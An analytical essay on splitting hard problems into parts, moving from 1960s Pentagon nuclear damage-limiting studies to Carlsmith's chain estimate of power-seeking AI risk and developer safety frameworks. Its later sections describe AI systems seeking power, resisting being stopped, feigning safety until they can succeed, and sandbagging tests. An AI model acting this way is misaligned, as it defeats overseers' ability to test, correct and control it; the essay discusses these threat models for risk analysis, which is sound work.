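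Neither approach requires a solution to the whole problem. Hitch wrote that analysts can recognize the general features of a larger problem without solving it in all its complexity. Enthoven and Rowen likewise thought that the search for a perfect overall solution distracted people from improvements they could actually make. A division doesn't have to be exact, then, but an analyst who wants to study a part separately should check that:

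- a better score on the part's criterion helps the larger goal, at least over the range of options under study;
- the budget or price for each shared resource roughly reflects what the resource is worth elsewhere;
- returns diminish, or the analyst has also compared options that are very different from the current one;
- spillovers are small, or someone who can see both sides has charged for them or allowed for them in the budgets;
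- activities closely connected to the part do not have badly wrong prices or targets of their own;
- no opponent can respond to a change in this part by shifting his effort to another;
- the people who run the part have reason to report its costs and results honestly;
- the connections will stay weak for as long as the decision matters.

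## Limiting damage from nuclear attack: a 1960s analysis across military services

Hitch got the chance to divide the defense budget by mission in 1961, when Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's new secretary of defense, made him the Pentagon's comptroller. According to *How Systems Analysis, Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, or Benefit-Cost Analysis First Became Influential* (Enthoven, 2019), McNamara invited him to carry out his ideas about "Programming and Systems Analysis". Three years later Glenn Kent, an Air Force general on the Pentagon's research staff, led a study of almost every way to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, whichever service would be responsible for each.

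### Budgeting by purpose

Before 1961, according to Time magazine, the Army, Navy and Air Force each received a slice of the budget and mostly decided for themselves how to spend it. Enthoven and Rowen compared the services to a college student whose father pays for anything the student can convince him is necessary. Unlike a household with a fixed income, the student can get more by asking for more, without giving anything up. The services presented their wishes as "requirements", officials bargained over them, and hardly anyone asked whether something else would do the job better. According to Time's *Vast Funds Are Spread Too Thin*, the Navy's Polaris missile and the Air Force's Minuteman met the same general specifications, and the Pentagon estimated that a combined program could save $1.5 billion over the years.

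Hitch's program budget put both missiles under one heading, along with the bombers that had the same job. Novick (1962), in *Program Budgeting*, described this as planning by outputs instead of inputs, the change Enthoven and Rowen had wanted. Officials also had to look several years ahead. Schlesinger (1967), in *Organizational Structures and Planning*, wrote that one aim of the reform was to consider the full cost of a policy instead of just its "down-payment".

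Putting substitutes under one heading makes them easier to compare, but any set of headings will separate some substitutes. *The New Defense Programming Concept*, an article by a Navy Department lawyer, lists nine programs. The first is Strategic Retaliatory Forces, and the second is Continental Air and Missile Defense Forces. An American missile that destroys a Soviet missile in its silo belongs to the first program, and an interceptor that destroys it above Chicago belongs to the second, though either would save the city.

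Removing too much duplication was also a risk. Enthoven and Rowen thought that rivalry gave the services a reason to propose alternatives and to criticize one another's weapons. An enemy who learned how to destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos would still have had to find the Polaris submarines, so the two systems were less redundant than they looked.

In 2021 Congress created a commission to reform the budgeting system that had grown out of Hitch's work. Lofgren (2022) reports that one congressman had agreed to consider a pilot program that would tie money to missions instead of specific hardware, which is close to Hitch's aim sixty years earlier.

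### How Kent's team compared the parts

Kent (2008) recalled in *Thinking About America's Defense* that Enthoven's office started a group early in 1964 to examine 18 issues in nuclear strategy. Kent thought several of them were parts of a single question about how far the United States could limit damage from an attack and how it should divide the money for doing so. The group's leader had no time for such a large study, so Kent's boss, Harold Brown, told Kent to do it himself. McNamara liked the first results and had each service and the civil defense office study its own contribution. Kent's team combined these studies that September in *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964).

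The main criterion was the percentage of the American population that would survive, but the team also estimated how much manufacturing would. To compare measures as different as a shelter and a destroyer, they calculated the cost of using each to offset another thousand pounds of Soviet missile payload. They then applied the equal-marginal-return rule, using a ruler to read the marginal returns off graphs.

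For one large Soviet force, Kent gave this division of the money needed for 70 percent of Americans to survive:

| Means of limiting damage | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fallout shelters | 5.2 |
| Missile defense around cities | 12.8 |
| Strikes on Soviet missiles and bombers before launch | about 6 |
| Defense against bombers | about 3 |
| Antisubmarine forces | about 1 |
| Total | 28 |

The figures are approximate. Kent had lost many of his graphs by the time he wrote this account, and the 1964 study gives a total of $31.4 billion for a force of the same cost.

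Strikes on missile silos show why the team didn't put all the money into one method. If a warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, a second warhead aimed at the same silo adds only 9 percentage points, so each point costs ten times as much. If the chance is 60 percent, the second adds 24 points. The Air Force's representative wanted two warheads per silo, but he insisted that Kent use 90 percent instead of 60, which defeated his own argument. He complained to the Air Force chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, that Kent was "selling the Air Force down the river". LeMay opened a meeting about the complaint by saying he intended to demote Kent to colonel, but he saw the flaw in the representative's argument and dropped the matter.

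Blast shelters, which protect people from the explosion as well as from fallout, saved about as many lives per dollar as missile defense at high levels of spending. The team left them out, mainly because they would not save any factories. The team also doubted that 90 percent of people would reach the shelters in time, or that they could safely come out afterward. These reasons are sensible, but the first adds protecting factories as a second goal alongside saving lives. The civil defense contractors never accepted the decision. Preliminary work mentioned in the study suggested that blast shelters in smaller, undefended cities, combined with missile defense elsewhere, might do better than missile defense alone, but the team didn't have enough data to pursue this.

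### What a combined study could see

*Damage Limiting*, a shorter study from January 1964, considered an attack by 200 bombers and 140 missiles. If the United States defended its cities only against missiles, the Soviets would send bombers to attack them, and if it defended them only against bombers, the Soviets would send missiles. Either defense alone saved nobody in this case, so an analyst who studied just one would have had good reason to cancel it. Fallout shelters alone would have left roughly 52 percent of the population alive, but shelters and both defenses together, for $15 billion, would have left 67 percent. The bomber defense cost only 5 to 10 percent as much as the missile defense.

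A combined study also had to account for how the Soviets would respond. Not long before, the Army had brought Brown an analysis of Nike-X, its proposed missile defense. The Army assumed that the Soviets would fire two missiles at each target, each carrying one warhead and nine decoys that radar could not tell from the warhead. It planned to fire two interceptors at each of the 20 objects, or 40 per site. If each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of success, the site had a 56 percent chance of stopping both warheads.

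Kent saw that the Army had assumed the United States would move last, when in fact the Soviets could watch the Army build its sites and then plan their attack. If they fired three missiles at a defended city, the third would meet no interceptors, and they could also attack cities that had no defense. In the January study, about $9 billion of missile and bomber defense might save up to 22 percent of the population if the Soviets attacked cities in order of value, whether defended or not. If they planned around the defenses, the United States would lose as much as 14 percentage points of that gain.

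The September study let the Soviets choose their targets in this way but not change their mix of missiles, submarines and bombers in response to American spending, so its results are somewhat optimistic.

The team also found cases where the equal-marginal-return rule failed. Missile defense cost $2.4 billion before anyone could use it. When the target was 50 percent survival, following the rule meant spending $6 billion on missile defense, but skipping it gave the same result for $2 billion less. Antisubmarine forces also had large starting costs. The best budget for them stayed near $2 billion until the survival target passed 75 percent, then jumped to about $15 billion.

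Elsewhere the exact division of money hardly mattered. In one case, the cheapest combination of antisubmarine forces and strikes on silos cost $15.0 billion. Spending $6.4 billion on antisubmarine forces and $8.8 billion on strikes would achieve the same result for $15.2 billion, and spending $10 billion and $5.4 billion would achieve it for $15.4 billion. A dispute between the Navy and Air Force over that $3.6 billion difference in the antisubmarine budget would have had little effect on how many people survived, while omitting the cheap bomber defense would have done far more harm.

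### The price of staying ahead

Kent's team also compared American spending with what the Soviets would have to spend. The ratios below are for the large Soviet force, which would cost $37 billion. The 90 percent row and the revised figures come from Kent.

| Americans surviving | US cost per dollar of Soviet cost, as published | Revised ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | |
| 60% | 0.6 | |
| 70% | 0.8 | about 2 |
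| 80% | 1.2 | |
| 85% | 1.4 | |
| 90% | 1.7 | probably 6 |

Kent explained that the published figures relied on the official exchange rate for the ruble, which made Soviet missiles look more expensive than they were. But according to the study, the Pentagon had priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers were building them. The two accounts conflict, and the reason for such a large revision is unclear.

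The published figures compare total costs, but what matters in an arms race is the cost of the next step. According to the study's table, if the Soviets added $12 billion worth of land-based missiles to the $37 billion force, the United States would have to spend another $16 billion to keep 70 percent of its people alive, or $1.33 for each extra Soviet dollar. Keeping 85 percent alive would take another $25.4 billion, or $2.12 per dollar. So the Soviets could gain by spending more even if Kent's revision was wrong.

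After seeing the revised figures, McNamara said that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. He pointed out that critics would describe 70 percent survival as 60 million dead. Kent's study was meant to find the best way to divide the money, but it helped persuade McNamara not to spend most of it. McNamara wanted to negotiate a treaty limiting nationwide missile defenses, which might lead to limits on offensive weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1972.

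### One set of calculations, several decisions

If McNamara had wanted the most survivors for his money, he would at least have built the fallout shelters. The September study estimated that they would save 40 to 60 million people across a wide range of attacks for $5.2 billion, or about $100 per life. Kent wrote that the government carried out none of the proposals, including the shelters.

The shelters would also cost less than the Soviets would have to spend to offset them. According to the January study, shelters would raise the number of reliable missiles the Soviets needed to kill half the population from 100 to 450. At the study's price of $25 million each, the 350 extra missiles would cost the Soviets $8.75 billion, while the shelters would cost the United States $5.8 billion. Adding $9.3 billion of missile and bomber defense would raise the number to 620, which would cost the Soviets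 only another $4.25 billion. The poor ratio for the whole package came from the other parts and from aiming for a high survival rate, so it was no reason to reject the shelters.

Someone who cared most about preventing war might reject even a cheap defense. The main calculations in the September study assumed that American warheads would reach Soviet silos while all the missiles were still inside, which would usually mean that the United States had struck first. If the Soviets fired everything at American cities first, about 14 percent more of the population would die. The United States could do better against such an attack by designing for it and buying no missiles to attack silos, but it would then do about 14 points worse in the case the main calculations assumed. Enthoven thought missiles aimed at silos would mostly hit empty ones, since the United States did not intend to strike first.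 Kent replied that one warhead per silo was worthwhile even if only a fifth of the silos were still full.

Both men were discussing how many people would survive a war, but these weapons could also affect whether one happened. McGuire (1967), in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, showed how accurate missiles with several warheads, combined with effective missile defense, could give an advantage to whichever side struck first. Each government would then have more reason to attack in a crisis and to fear that the other would.

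Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 210 million Americans and that new forces would raise survival in a war from 50 to 70 percent. Deaths would fall from 105 million to 63 million. But if the same forces raised the chance of war from 3 to 5 percent, the expected number of deaths would be 3.15 million with or without them. Kent's team did not estimate how its options would change the chance of war, and probably could not have done so with any confidence.

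McGuire expected technology to favor defense and thought that defense might partly replace deterrence. A secret study, *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, also found no reason for "current despair" about limiting damage. People who accepted the same method could therefore still disagree about what to do, because their forecasts or goals differed.

The January study called the total budget "a matter of judgment" and its division "a technical sub-optimization problem". Combining the parts correctly can show what each goal would cost, which may change people's minds about which to pursue, as it did with McNamara. But someone still has to decide how much safety in a war is worth if it makes war more likely. Even the division of the budget was not purely technical, since the team rejected blast shelters partly to save factories.

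### "Cost-effective at the margin"

The comparison between the attacker's costs and the defender's returned in the 1980s, when President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was looking for ways to stop ballistic missiles. In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed that any new defense had to work, survive attack, and be "cost effective at the margin". The last test meant that adding defenses had to be cheap enough that the other side would have no incentive to add missiles. Otherwise, Nitze argued, the defense might encourage the Soviets to build the weapons it was supposed to make useless.

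In *A Curious Criterion*, Costlow (2022) objects that critics of missile defense treat failing this test as enough reason to reject a system. He points out that the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion and that an enemy could surely sink it for much less, yet nobody rejects carriers for that reason alone. He also argues that the right amount to spend depends on what the defense protects. If the United States shot down ten North Korean warheads headed for major cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads.

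He is right that the ratio leaves out the value of the cities, much as McKean's ratio of targets to cost left out the value of a target. But Nitze's test was about what the opponent would do next, and we can't work that out from the value of the cities. Suppose an attacker can add a warhead for $20 million and the defender can stop it for $40 million. If the attacker responds to each new defense with another warhead, then after a hundred rounds the defender has spent $4 billion and the attacker $2 billion, and as many warheads get through as before, however valuable the cities are.

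The carrier comparison is weaker than it looks, because a carrier can be useful in many places where nobody can sink it. Where a rival can sink it cheaply, that is a good reason to worry about carriers too. Nitze said in 1986 that his test applied to other military systems.

Costlow argues more convincingly that the opponent may not respond in this way. The test assumes that the opponent knows the true costs, wants to spend more, can afford to, and does not already believe it can get through the defense. He doubts that these assumptions usually hold, and notes that senior Russian officials have said they can already defeat American defenses. He also thinks a defense that could stop 200 missiles might deter an attack even if a larger attack could overwhelm it, since an attacker who fired that many missiles would risk full retaliation.

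Whether a bad cost ratio matters therefore depends on the opponent. McNamara had good reason to avoid a race in which the United States spent two dollars for every Soviet dollar, because the Soviet Union could afford many more missiles. Against North Korea, the United States could pay ten times as much per warhead and still stay ahead. But if Russia or China saw the same interceptors as a threat and built more missiles in response, Americans might end up less safe overall, even if they were safer from North Korea.

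## Estimating AI catastrophe as a chain of steps

Kent's team divided the problem of surviving a nuclear attack among the forces that might limit the damage. To estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, one can instead divide the problem into steps that would all have to happen, and estimate the chance of each. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a well-known estimate of this kind in 2021.

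Neither Carlsmith nor his critics discussed his estimate in RAND's terms, so treating it as suboptimization is an interpretation. The fit is imperfect, because Carlsmith was estimating a probability, not choosing the best option. But each step in such an estimate can look reasonable by itself while the total is badly wrong. People who use the steps to decide what to work on are suboptimizing in the ordinary sense.

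### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. He worried that such a system, if it had the wrong goals, would have reason to seek power, since money, computers and influence help with almost any goal. It would also have reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

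He estimated the chance that this would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
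| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

On the third premise, Carlsmith thought developers might make a lot of progress by training systems not to seek power, and that ordinary tests would reveal many problems before release. But a system might pretend to be safe, or competition might push developers to release one they had doubts about. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, but far less than humanity losing control of everything. He expected people to react strongly to damage on that scale, though not necessarily well enough.

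He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, so it doesn't show which ones he had changed his mind about.

The 65 percent for the first premise reflects what Carlsmith expected of AI progress in 2021, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Someone who now thought the first premise was certain could divide the product by 0.65, which would raise it from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. But the other numbers would probably have to change too. In discussing how hard it would be to make these systems safe, Carlsmith noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had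 much less time.

### Assuming that the earlier steps have happened

Multiplying the chances of the steps is valid, because the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given that the first has happened. People make mistakes when they estimate the second chance as if the first were still in doubt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could destroy humanity, calls the usual result of estimating a chain of steps the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and put Trump's chances at 2 percent. Giving each stage a 50 percent chance produces nearly the same answer, since 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent.

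*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates the following spring. But a Trump who was still in the race by then would already have shown that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. Trump did win the nomination, though one upset can't show that the 2 percent estimate was wrong.

People may also avoid high probabilities because they sound overconfident. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, splits this into roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention if he did. A forecaster who had learned to distrust high confidence might have replaced the 90 percent with a lower number,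 making the overall estimate too low.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will tend toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

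Carlsmith had also tried a version with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. This is weak evidence that the number of steps wasn't driving the answer. Three steps should otherwise have given a noticeably higher one, but Carlsmith had tried to make his versions consistent. When Soares tested himself, his quick estimates came to 77 percent with three steps and 69 percent with six, a modest drop in the direction he had predicted.

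### Averaging across experts

The same mistake can arise when an analyst combines the views of several people. Suppose half of a group of experts give each of six steps a 90 percent chance and the other half give each step 10 percent. Multiplying the steps gives a 53 percent chance of catastrophe for the first half and one in a million for the second, an average of about 27 percent. But if the analyst first averages the experts' answers at each step, every step gets 50 percent and the product is 1.6 percent.

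The gap comes from failing to condition the second step on the first. At the start, the analyst has no reason to trust either half of the experts more. If the first step happens, the experts who gave it 90 percent look nine times as credible as those who gave it 10 percent. The analyst should then give them 90 percent of the weight, so the chance of the second step becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent.

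| Step | Plain average | Average reweighted after each earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 89% |
| Fourth, fifth and sixth | 50% each | about 90% each |
| All six | 1.6% | 27% |

One person who can't decide which half of the experts to believe is in the same position. Soares similarly wrote that if the first few steps happen, some underlying cause is probably pushing all of them in the same direction.

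Averaging the experts' estimates for each step before multiplying can also make the answer too high. Suppose half the experts give the first three steps 90 percent and the last three 10 percent, while the other half do the reverse. Every expert then thinks the chance of catastrophe is about 0.07 percent. But each step still averages 50 percent, so the product is 1.6 percent, more than twenty times what any expert believes. Hitch warned against this kind of averaging when he discussed submarine screens. The analyst should multiply each expert's estimates together before combining the results, although giving every expert equal weight is still a judgment.

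### When an argument really has many steps

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments do have many steps. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should break the prediction into steps and multiply their probabilities. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one underlying fact, such as Trump being a very good campaigner, would make several steps likely, the analyst should make that fact a separate step.

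Soares wanted analysts to break the opposite conclusion, that humanity will survive, into steps as well. For example, he supposed that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and are good at it. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to only a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith had restated his own argument in an appendix as a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, but merely restating the argument does not test it in this way.

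Carlsmith answered that survival surely doesn't require all three conditions, since a fairly mediocre group of researchers might solve an easy problem. This is a good objection to those numbers, but the exercise is still useful. An analyst who gets 5 percent for catastrophe from one chain and 77.5 percent from the other has learned that at least one of them includes unnecessary steps or inconsistent probabilities.

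### Routes that the steps leave out

A chain also gives too low an estimate if the outcome can happen without some of the steps. Carlsmith acknowledged that his product was a lower bound for this reason. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excluded catastrophes in which people misuse AI, or in which AI goes wrong without seeking power.

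Listing many alternative routes can cause the opposite error, an overestimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. Suppose an analyst lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one occurring is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the right figure for each was 1 percent, the combined chance should have been under 10 percent.

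People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. College students divided 100 failed starts among the branches. Some students got a diagram without three of the named branches, so they should have assigned those branches' share to "other".

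*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) repeats the figures. The middle column below shows the combined share that people who saw the full diagram gave to "other" and the missing branches.

| Group and missing branches | Share "other" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
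| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The groups were fairly small, with 93 students seeing the full diagram and 29 and 26 seeing the shorter ones. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, but there were only 29 of them. A second study replicated the finding with lay people, and also found that those who saw a shorter diagram thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

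The students may have been less careless than they seem, because the instructions described the branches on the diagram as "major deficiencies" and it was reasonable to assume that anything missing was minor. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this kind of explanation by varying how credible the cover story was. People who read a published estimate of AI risk are in much the same position, since they will tend to assume that a careful author has included the important routes to catastrophe.

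In the fault-tree experiments, people also judged a branch more important when it was split in two. Adding detail can therefore tend to raise an estimate when the analyst splits one of several alternative causes, but it tends to lower the estimate when the analyst splits a chain into more required steps.

### Whether breaking up an estimate makes it more accurate

Forecasters have often assumed that breaking a hard estimate into parts is safe because the errors will partly cancel. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested this with 280 people and ten quantities the researchers could look up. Some people guessed each quantity directly, while others guessed several components and multiplied them. The researchers measured error as a ratio, so a guess of twice or half the true value has an error of 2.

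| Quantity | Error of direct guesses | Error using components |
|---|---|---|
| US auto accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US | 34 | 1.7 |
| World wheat production | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Breaking the estimate into parts improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or more, and reduced it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong described the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. For the small quantities, the median error rose by about half.

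In the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each component as much as about the answer, so breaking up the problem only gave them more things to get wrong. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that the components should be easier to estimate than the whole, and that their errors should not all be in the same direction. If two components are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high, and with six such components it is about three times the true value.

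Carlsmith's premises may fail both conditions. People may be no better at judging how hard it will be to make AI safe than at judging the overall danger, and someone who is gloomy about technology or governments may be too pessimistic at every step. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its subjects estimated existing quantities rather than the chance of something unprecedented. But it gives no reason to trust an estimate more simply because it combines six numbers.

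### Finding out where people disagree

Explicit steps are more clearly useful for showing where people disagree. If Carlsmith and Soares had given only their overall estimates, readers would have known that the estimates were far apart but not why.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to build | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems much harder | 40% | 90% |
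| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's. Together, the third and fifth steps account for a factor of 5.3, and the other four account for a factor of 2.5.

Soares and Carlsmith's disagreement about the fifth step was partly about whether dangerous abilities would arrive suddenly. Soares thought an AI might be able to design microscopic machines that could kill everyone, and that a system which got 90 percent of the way to a working design would not have 90 percent of the effect. He also said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found the comparison with children fairly convincing but doubted the argument about microscopic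 machines. He noted that the first airplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and that it took years before airplanes could cross the Atlantic. If AI improves that gradually, people will see smaller failures first and may be able to correct them.

Part of the gap may exist because Soares replaced Carlsmith's definition of the AI systems worth worrying about with his own. It is also hard to know what would change either man's mind, since nobody can directly observe whether a premise such as "safe systems are much harder to build" is true.

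In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for observable steps (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, and asked each what events would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From the answers, it wrote 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for over a year.

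Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or did not happen. The researchers used these answers to measure how much a forecaster could expect to learn from each question. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent. An event with an even chance of happening would move her to 15 percent if it happened and 5 percent if it did not, so she expects to move by 5 points. Another event would move her to 60 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening, so she expects to move by about 1 point. The second question is therefore less useful, even though it could change her estimate more.

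Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Interview questions due to be settled after 2030 also did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favored the interviews, because the website questions weren't chosen for this purpose. The raters were few and fairly skeptical about AI risk, and they were only predicting how they would react to the answers. McCaslin and colleagues suggested checking, as the questions are settled, whether forecasters change their minds as they expected.

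These events can be evidence without being links in a chain, so nobody has to multiply their probabilities together. A frozen bank account, for example, can be evidence about how much control people are giving to AI even if it doesn't lead to extinction. However, the researchers noted that calculating a question's value for each person and then averaging can give quite a different result from averaging people's changes of opinion first.

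### What counts as a catastrophe

Every estimate so far depends on how existential catastrophe is defined, which has to be settled before any of the steps. Carlsmith defines it roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. He took the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and admitted that it was hard to make precise. If the definition counts every physically possible future, a world under a permanent dictator may not be an existential catastrophe, because the dictator could always choose to be kind. If it instead considers how likely the good futures are, learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe.

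McCaslin and colleagues used a much clearer test, whether the world's population would fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. But that test would not count a case in which AI systems took permanent control and left eight billion people alive and comfortable, which Carlsmith would very probably call a catastrophe. If an AI-related disaster killed 500 million people and the world recovered, it might not count under either definition. An earlier tournament by the institute, held in 2022 with 169 forecasters according to Hadshar, covered both existential and catastrophic risks. Ezra Karger, one of its organizers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they asked about extinction and catastrophe separately.

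The deadline matters too. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith's report asks whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe by 2070 instead of whether it will reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If the world reaches 2070 without a catastrophe but still faces a 1 percent risk every year, it has succeeded by Carlsmith's test, even though the chance of a catastrophe in the following century is about 63 percent.

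The definition also affects which steps are worth working on. Suppose two hypothetical policies are applied to Carlsmith's 2021 figures. The first, better testing before release, halves the chance of the fourth step, in which AI systems do more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. The second, better emergency controls, halves the chance of the fifth step, in which that damage grows into a permanent loss of human power.

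| | Over $1 trillion of damage | Permanent loss of human power |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 13.5% | 5.4% |
| Better testing | 6.8% | 2.7% |
| Better emergency controls | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Better testing that catches only the easier failures | 6.8% | 5.4% |

Someone who wants to prevent the loss of human power should be indifferent between the first two policies if they cost the same. Emergency controls have no value to someone who judges policies by trillion-dollar damage. Neither column would include a slow loss of human influence with no such damage along the way.

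The last row of the table allows for a spillover between the steps. Carlsmith expected visible failures to lead to recalls, new laws and even bans. He also thought a system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after release, until it had a good chance of succeeding. Testing might therefore catch mainly the clumsy systems, whose failures people could have contained and learned from. If that doubled the chance that any remaining failure would grow out of control, from 40 to 80 percent, testing would still halve the chance of trillion-dollar damage but would not lower the chance of humans losing power.

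## Setting AI risk limits one domain and one developer at a time

Carlsmith traced the steps of one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seize power. The companies that build the most capable AI also worry about other kinds, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the severe dangers the company watches for and the protections it plans if its models could cause them. Each company judges mainly its own models, so the frameworks divide the problem by developer as well as by domain.

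### Four lists of dangers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI wants to prevent "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A companion post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, lists areas OpenAI was still studying, including nuclear weapons, AI that copies itself, and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, through measures such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning.

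Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds. They cover known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and AI that automates research. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, so its bar is higher than OpenAI's. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, though Anthropic can discuss further dangers in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months.

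Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, loss of control and harmful manipulation, in which AI could change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four risks for every developer that signs it and requires signatories to look for others. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar California law.

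| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Two thresholds | Threshold | Named risk |
| Cyberattack | Threshold | No threshold | Threshold | Named risk |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | A capability that can add to other risks |
| Loss of control | Under study | Threshold | Exploratory threshold | Named risk |
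| Manipulation | Outside the framework | No threshold | Threshold | Named risk |

Whether a model that is very good at hacking crosses a formal threshold therefore depends partly on who built it.

### From threat to safeguard

OpenAI's handling of the risk of cyberattacks in 2026 shows how limits work in a single domain. The threat is that attackers will use a model to break into important computer systems. In August, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. Based on test results and experts' assessments, the company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" capability, the higher of the two levels in its framework.

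On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A model at the lower level, "High", needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs and that the company was rewriting the framework.

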